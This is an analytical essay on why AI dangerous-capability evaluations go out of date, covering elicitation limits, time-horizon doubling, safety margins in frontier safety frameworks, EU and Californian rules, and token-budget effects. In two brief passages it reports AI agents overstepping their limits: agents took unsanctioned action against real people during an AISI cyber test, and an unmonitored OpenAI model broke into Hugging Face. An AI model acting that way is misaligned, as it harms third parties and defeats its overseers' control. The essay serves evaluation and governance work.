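# How Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Go Out of Date, and Whether Nowcasting Can Keep Them Current

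## How a capability test goes out of date

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and governments and independent groups run others. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and officials use them to decide what new rules should require. These decisions often come weeks or months after the test. By then, users may have found better ways of working with the model, its developer may have trained it further, and a competitor may have released a stronger one.

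A stale evaluation is a result that was sound for its test date and set-up but misstates capability by the time someone acts on it. Economists have a similar problem because official figures for national output arrive late and are later revised. They handle it by nowcasting, which means estimating the present value from the data already available. The source of the error determines whether nowcasting would work for AI capability and whether it would beat simpler remedies.

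### The tests and the people who run them

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes three common methods. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores on standard sets of questions and tasks with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe to release. It is mostly automatic and takes days. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify an obstacle that stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model would get someone past it. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near the threshold for dangerous capability. In a threat simulation, which is more direct, novices work through a safe imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how many in each group succeed. These trials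 cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, instead of for every release.

A test score means little without a threshold to compare it with. Developers set thresholds in advance in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which name the capabilities they would find intolerable without extra safeguards. A typical threshold is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Deciding whether a score meets that threshold takes judgement. In virology, developers may compare novices using the model with PhD-level experts. If the novices still do much worse on the key tasks, the bottleneck is probably intact. Where the evidence is thin, developers can add a safety margin between the tested level and the level they consider dangerous.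 If a model gets past every bottleneck, the developer either adds safeguards as a precaution or moves on to a threat simulation.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that an impressive skill is dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. The same model can therefore matter a great deal to a trained virologist with a lab but hardly at all to someone without a lab.

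The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that run their own tests. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, and the two bodies worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Independent groups depend on what developers let them see and publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had privileged access to the developer Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

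AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack, show how quickly a test result can go out of date. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range built to resemble a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest of these in every completed run, while the same company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Once GPT-6 Astra existed, Sol's failures were still accurate results for Sol, but they no longer indicated what AI could do to a better-defended network.

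### Four dates

Four dates matter to a capability test result: when the testers ran the test, when they reported the result, when the developer released the model, and when someone made a decision based on the result. Their order varies. A developer following its own framework usually tries to test before release, while an outside group may start testing after release and report even later.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its scores for public models, explains why testing takes so long. Staff set up access to the model, try it on a small practice set, and choose a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and a way to work in steps. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. This could take a day in theory, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have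 to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. After the page's May 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 still had no score.

Testing can also stop. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. Developers had no reason to stop developing their models during the pause.

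Decision time is the hardest of the four dates to pin down because many decisions are ongoing. A developer that keeps selling a model under the same safeguards relies on the old test every day, and a regulation based on last year's scores may stay in force for years. Readers also often cannot tell how old a result is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full text stated when the evaluation took place.

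### Five sources of error

At decision time the gap between a score and the truth can have five sources.

| Source of the error | When it arises | Would rerunning the same test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability that the testers failed to bring out | On the test date | No |
| Enhancements to the same model since the test | After the test | Only if testers adopt the new methods |
| Later checkpoints of the same model | After the test | Yes, on the new checkpoint |
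| Newer models from any developer | After the test | Yes, if testers can get the new model |
| Tests too easy to register the gain | On the test date, and worse with each stronger model | No |

Enhancements, later checkpoints and newer models make a correct test result go out of date. Missed capabilities and tests that are too easy make a result wrong from the start, so publishing the report sooner would not help.

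Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and testers cannot know when they have done enough of it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can therefore set a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or scaffold. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory bugs, then 71% after a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold.

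That example could belong in either of the first two rows of the table. If a competent tester could have built the scaffold on the test date, the score was wrong from the start. It went out of date if the scaffold depended on ideas that came later. The boundary is blurry, but it matters because more effort at the time of testing can fix only the first problem. To allow for later ideas, a decision-maker needs a margin or another test.

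Enhancements can be cheap because they change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) only slightly or not at all. They include better prompts, tools and scaffolds, as well as small fine-tunes (short rounds of extra training for a specific purpose). The Frontier Model Forum notes that these techniques often improve quickly just after a release, when many more people start working with the model. Developers know about the problem, though at least one has said little about handling it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent rating, gave that developer's framework 25% for its account of how enhancements enter into capability assessments.

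A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training. Some developers are experimenting with testing a checkpoint close to the final one, then using automatic measures to confirm that later changes stay within bounds. The Forum judges that these techniques are not yet reliable. The released model may therefore differ from the one tested, even when testing and release happen in the same month.

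Tests that are too easy cause a different problem. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the limit of its ability precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening at METR with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two models within that range could differ several-fold without the test reliably telling them apart. By July 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting the same problem in cyber benchmarks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant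 to AI research were getting harder to measure. An easy test can also hide that an old result is out of date, because last year's model and this year's may both score near the maximum.

### Which capability the decision needs

A decision may depend on what a particular model can do with today's methods, or on what the best available model can do, whoever made it. A developer choosing safeguards for its own product mostly needs to know about that product, since newer models elsewhere do not make it any more capable. A government deciding how fast hospitals must patch their software needs to know what the best available model can do. Even a careful evaluation of one model is of little use to it once attackers have stopped using that model.

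CSIS recommends asking how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has, and those tools include other companies' models. A model that adds a good deal of risk when it is released in January may add almost none by December if everyone can get something better by then, even though the model itself is no safer.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one public at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap depends partly on how the audit filled in missing test dates. Among the papers that stated a test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor add that a paper that tested weaker models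 isn't necessarily wrong, since a rerun on the best model might reach the same conclusion.

### Time horizons

To measure how far an old estimate of the frontier has fallen behind, we need a scale on which capability grows at a measurable rate. The most widely used is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes or can run unattended.

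The original study used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from one-second choices to projects of many hours. Skilled people attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, *t*. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rate against the logarithm of *t*:

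p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β (ln h − ln t)

Here *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, x is zero and the formula gives a success rate of one half. An 80% success rate requires x = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, *h*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. The odds of success are then roughly *h*/*t*, so the model succeeds about a third of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

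The curve is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

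Finally, Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time of the best models' horizon. They estimated the doubling time at 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In its enlarged suite of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and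 estimated the rest. The estimated growth rate also depends on the period chosen. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months when they used only 2024 models.

### The arithmetic of ageing

If the frontier horizon doubles every T months, an estimate that is L months old is too low by a factor of

2^(L/T)

For cyber tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a November 2025 estimate of 8 months for T and a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. A three-month-old estimate of the frontier is low by a factor of 1.3 at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster. At six months, the factors are 1.7 and 2.4. If a report puts the frontier at two-hour tasks, the true figure six months later would be about 3.4 hours at the slower rate or 4.8 hours at the faster, so a decision-maker who corrects for the report's age still has to choose between the two.

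L should be measured from the release of the model that set the old frontier, because the trend line is based on release dates. A score published two months after that release is therefore already two months old.

The formula describes the frontier, not any single model. A model such as GPT-5.6 Sol improves only when someone builds a better scaffold for it or trains it further, at a rate that need not be related to T. The frontier also moves in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra reports estimated horizons of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the later estimate is very uncertain. The estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, while even the 4.7-month doubling time would have predicted a factor of 1.4.

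People who accept all this still hold four main views about what to do. The first is that a test remains usable if the developer keeps a safety margin and retests after a stated amount of time, computing power or change. The second is that testers should measure capability at many levels of spending, so that decision-makers can see what a bigger budget would buy. The third, nowcasting, is that testers should update an estimate of current capability as each new piece of data arrives. The fourth is that decisions should follow rules that don't require a current estimate.

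## View one: a test holds within a safety margin until the next retest

A decision-maker can often act knowing only that a model falls well short of the dangerous level, without knowing exactly how capable it is. An old test can still show this if the score was low enough. A six-month-old estimate of the cyber frontier may be too low by a factor of 2.4, but if the dangerous level is ten times the estimate, that error doesn't change the decision.

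The first frontier safety frameworks turned this reasoning into a procedure. The developer tests a model with good elicitation and checks that the result falls short of the dangerous level by a safety margin. It then relies on that result until it reaches a retest trigger, a stated amount of time, compute or change chosen so that the margin can't run out before the next test.

Outsiders can check a retest rule like this fairly easily, since they need only the date of the last test, its result and a figure for how much has changed. The rule also keeps costs down, because developers can save expensive trials with human participants for models that approach the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated evaluations, which can keep pace with frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to confirm that the automated ones still work. Finally, the developer can fix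 the rule in advance, before it has a finished model, a launch date and a reason to interpret a worrying score leniently.

### Effective compute and the first triggers

A trigger needs a measure of change. The early frameworks used effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new training method gets the same result with a third of the computation. A model trained with it on the same hardware for the same time has three times the effective compute of its predecessor. If the developer also triples the hardware, the model has nine times as much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this combination, a ninefold rise in a year, to illustrate an ordinary pace of progress. Developers can count computation directly, but they have to infer efficiency by comparing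 how much computation the old and new methods need to reach the same score, and the answer can depend on which score they choose.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months of accumulated enhancements.

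| Framework | Compute trigger | Time to reach it at ninefold growth a year | Time trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 7.6 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× | 3.8 months | None stated as a number |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 9.8 months | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | 7.6 months | 6 months of enhancements |

At that pace, the time triggers would always have come first, so the compute triggers mainly guarded against a sudden large training run.

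Anthropic's 2023 policy also set the size of the margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If a model passed with exactly that margin, the developer could scale up fourfold before the compute trigger required another test, which would leave a factor of 1.5. That remaining margin had to cover any capability the first test had missed and any improvement in tools since.

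### Why the numbers disappeared

After a year under the policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and listed the lapses it found on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because no available technique could predict it with confidence. There, the company relied on past observations and rough predictions.

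Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. On the missing margin, it argued that capabilities were still rising fairly smoothly with scale, though it accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The three-day delay hardly matters, except that it shows an advantage of the old rule, which set a deadline against which lateness could be measured. The missing margin matters much more because the whole approach depends on knowing how far a model is from danger. Anthropic was the first company to quantify that distance, and it could not measure it in that domain.

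The October 2024 revision dropped the sixfold margin, along with a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. Anthropic explained in its change log that specific methods can go out of date when new research appears, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to know what the margin should be. The new version instead required testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests because the three-month deadline had pushed teams towards frequent rather than thorough tests.

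Compute triggers had a separate problem. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning, meaning models that work through a problem at length before answering, could produce new capabilities with less additional training than before. A rule that requires a retest only when training compute doubles will miss such gains. It will also miss gains from better prompts and tools that users find after release, because these don't appear in the developer's training records.

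Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was instead a response to competition. The company argued that if it paused to meet its own standards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

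Commentators disagree about how much this weakened the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some readers to be upset at the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Both points count against the claim that view one fixes its rules in advance, because a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did when it changed its time trigger after 13 months. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that other commitments had been weakened without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision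 from a retreat.

### What the frameworks require now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, replaces the compute trigger with a publication schedule. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also produce an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

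Just before a new Risk Report appears, the information in the previous one could be seven months old. The two additional triggers should catch a major new model in that time, but neither mentions a better scaffold or tool for a model that is already on sale. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as "significantly" more capable. An outside firm will check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but it will not review whether those judgements were right.

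Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI measures a model's capabilities during development and before each deployment that the framework covers. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, which must stop if OpenAI has not yet specified suitable safeguards.

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, while OpenAI was not monitoring it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation given by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The safety margin in view one is supposed to cover such underestimates. But the framework applied its thresholds mainly to decisions about safeguards and release, while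 a separate judgement about risk determined which research runs to monitor.

OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, more cautiously. It decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and from then on it monitored all use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra and kept many of the model's training and evaluation jobs paused until the jobs met those requirements. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The procedure worked as its defenders would want, because the company acted on a possible crossing, retested within weeks and changed the rating.

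Even so, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond the existing framework, most of which dated from December 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews guarantee that a model is reassessed when its exposure increases, but they do less for a model that has been on sale for six months while users improve their tools.

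Google DeepMind also dropped its numbers. In its 2025 revision, the company promises to test its most powerful models regularly and to set an alert threshold low enough to give warning before a model could reach a dangerous level between rounds. It may test more often, or move the threshold, if progress uses up the margin too quickly. This approach still follows view one, but outsiders can no longer tell when a test is overdue.

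Developers have begun to treat a safety margin as gone when they can no longer show that it exists. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This approach is reasonable, and it removes the need for a precise estimate at that threshold. But it doesn't help at the next threshold up, where the developer must again show that its models fall short.

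### European and Californian duties

The law now requires some updating, whatever a company's own framework says. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), whose safety chapter comes close to writing view one into regulation. Signatories must allow a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for capability gains after the assessment and weak elicitation during it. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points that they define themselves, based on measures such as time, training compute or the compute a model may use when it runs.

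For each model covered by the Code, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think that this justification no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further post-training, new tools and more computation when the model is used. If the developer makes the change, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month.

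California's SB 53, also from 2025, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its published framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

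Both regimes leave the definition of an important change largely to the developer. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the law leaves unclear what a violation is. Vague wording in a framework therefore makes a violation harder to prove. A regulator could easily show that a company had missed a fourfold compute trigger, but would struggle to show that it had been wrong to call a new model only somewhat more capable. OpenAI (2026) responded to the new rules by writing a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own approach.

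The same study scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk tolerances and thresholds, the median was 17%, and a framework that combined every company's best practices would have scored only 39%. One developer's 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements was therefore low, but in line with the other scores. The study measured companies' written commitments, so a company could test enhancements carefully and still score badly. It also came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

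### How long a margin lasts

A safety margin of *M* in effective compute, with effective compute growing by a factor of *g* each year, lasts

12 × ln *M* / ln *g* months

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold margin lasts about nine months, even if the developer adds no hardware. The table below adds Anthropic's illustrative figures of threefold for algorithms alone and ninefold for algorithms and hardware together.

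| Margin | Lasts at 3× a year | Lasts at 6× a year | Lasts at 9× a year | Left after an enhancement worth 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 15 months | 9 months | 8 months | Nothing |
| 6× | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months | 1.2× |
| 20× | 33 months | 20 months | 16 months | 4× |

These durations apply to a developer's line of models. For a single model already on sale, the last column matters more. Researchers can measure an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to rise to produce the same improvement. An enhancement with a gain of five uses up a fourfold margin on the day it appears. It leaves a factor of 1.2 in a sixfold margin, which algorithmic progress at sixfold a year would use up in about five weeks.

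Defenders of view one can answer that these examples only show that the margin is too small. A margin has to cover the growth allowed before the next test, multiplied by the largest enhancement likely to arrive in the meantime. If a fourfold increase in compute triggers a retest and the largest likely enhancement is fivefold, the margin must be twentyfold. A larger margin means safeguards have to start earlier. At ninefold growth a year, a developer with a twentyfold margin would need them about 16 months before its models became dangerous, compared with 10 months for a sixfold margin. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

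A developer would also have to show that the larger margin existed, and a low score may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hardest cyber range, and testers could not have predicted from those failures that GPT-6 Astra would solve it. A score of zero shows that a model is below the easiest level the test can register, but not how far below. To measure the distance, testers need easier tasks that a model starts to pass well before it becomes dangerous. They also need some evidence, which Anthropic lacked in 2024, of how progress on those tasks relates to progress on the dangerous capability itself.

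The defenders' second answer is to retest on a fixed schedule. A schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing or measuring a change, so it catches new scaffolds built by users as well as new training by the developer. It also limits how much capability can grow between tests. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, which would leave a factor of 1.6 from a fourfold margin. Over three months, the growth is about 1.6 and the remaining margin about 2.6. Neither remainder would cover a fivefold enhancement, and Anthropic found that testing every three months reduced quality. Automation should have made frequent tests cheaper since then, but a rerun with last year's scaffold will miss the gains from newer scaffolds that the retest was meant to measure.

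The defenders' remaining answer is forecasting. If testers could predict which enhancements would arrive before the next test, they could set the margin to match instead of always keeping a twentyfold one. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for informal estimates of this kind, and the EU Code's margin implies them. Forecasting seems the most promising of the defenders' answers, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made view one attractive. The forecaster would have to estimate how capability responds to better tools, more computation and time since the last test, and would need new data to keep those estimates current.

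## View two: a test should trace how capability rises with spending

Testers can measure on the day of the test how capability responds to more computation, without waiting for new data. They run the same model at several levels of spending and record its success rate at each. AISI and Noam Brown of OpenAI both recommend this. They consider a score at a single budget a lower bound on capability, so they think evaluators should publish the whole curve and, where it is still rising, extrapolate it to higher budgets.

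The spending here is on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and limit it with a token budget for each task. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety, and proposed that developers update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high spending. In his slides for Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, he wrote that typical safety evaluations cost under $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million.

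A curve should also stay useful longer than a single score, because computation gets cheaper. Suppose officials worry about criminals who would spend $10 on an attempt, and $10 buys 2 million tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold in a year, $10 will then buy 20 million. A test that ran to 50 million tokens already shows what the model can do with that many, while one that stopped at 2 million does not. If the price keeps falling at that rate, the longer test will cover a $10 attempt until about 17 months after the test. The curve applies only to the model and scaffold tested, so a newer model or a better scaffold needs a new measurement.

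### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester can spend a large budget serially, on one long run in which the model explores, makes mistakes and fixes them. Or the tester can spend it in parallel, on several shorter runs that each start afresh. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Repeated attempts help an attacker who can tell which one worked, but they don't help with a task that needs more steps than each short run allows.

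Because of that second problem, a fixed cap distorts results in a predictable direction. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any tested agent (a model working in steps with tools) needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a skilled human. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, tokens rise as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This means a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Because these counts come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, the pattern seems to reflect the work a task requires and not just wasted tokens.

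Suppose a one-hour task takes at least a million tokens to solve. If the tokens needed grow in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), a cap of 2.5 million tokens rules out every task longer than two and a half hours, however able the model is. With an exponent of 0.7, the limit is 3.7 hours. Shorter tasks still get a full attempt, so the cap causes failures only on long tasks, where a time-horizon estimate is most sensitive to them. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

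The exponent may not hold outside these two fields. AISI's own rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Unless those figures are read very loosely, token use rises faster than the exponent implies. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found that tokens per correct answer grow more slowly than human time. But the models there were limited mainly by reliability. Their chance of success fell exponentially as problems got longer, and a bigger budget for a single attempt may not fix that.

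### AISI's budget studies

AISI first studied the question in March 2026, in a joint project with the AI security company Irregular. Each ran part of its private set of cyber tasks with a far larger budget than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models released from November 2025 onward gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

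AISI found the same pattern on its cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau in performance as the number of tokens increased. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The evidence is weaker above 10 million tokens, where AISI averaged only five runs for some models, compared with 15 up to that point.

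Cyber tasks might be a special case, so the institute's researchers went on to test other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers seven benchmarks and 12 models, but only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were tested on all seven. The researchers tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The cyber results came from earlier AISI work with a similar set-up. Models could submit answers repeatedly, either with no feedback or with a note on whether the answer was right, and every model made five attempts at each task under each of these two conditions. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

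The researchers then compared scores at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with scores at their own, larger cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
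| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The usual budgets in the two software rows were already large, so those rows are weak evidence against the view. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the subset had only 12 problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them. HealthBench is the real exception, because all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times as large.

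On the cyber benchmarks, most models were still improving when they reached the token limit. This was true of all ten models on the 71 short hacking challenges, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, and of three of the five models on The Last Ones, which had a limit of 100 million. The other two probably levelled off for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of it. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model can't get any further or that it has little of the test left to complete.

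McFadyen and colleagues took the low-budget scores on these curves from the early stretches of long runs. METR, in a review of ways to measure agents when scores depend on spending, points out that this gives the same results as separate runs at each budget only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how long it expects to have. A person with a day to work plans differently from one with a week. If models do too, an agent expecting 50 million tokens will score lower after 2 million than one expecting only 2 million, and the curve will overstate how much the extra tokens helped. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

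### What the budget does to time horizons

AISI's most important result for the question of stale tests is that the measured time horizon depends on the token budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. The choice of budget therefore moved the estimate as much as a year of progress would have, so a test run with too small a budget could be as wrong on the day it finished as a test that was about a year old.

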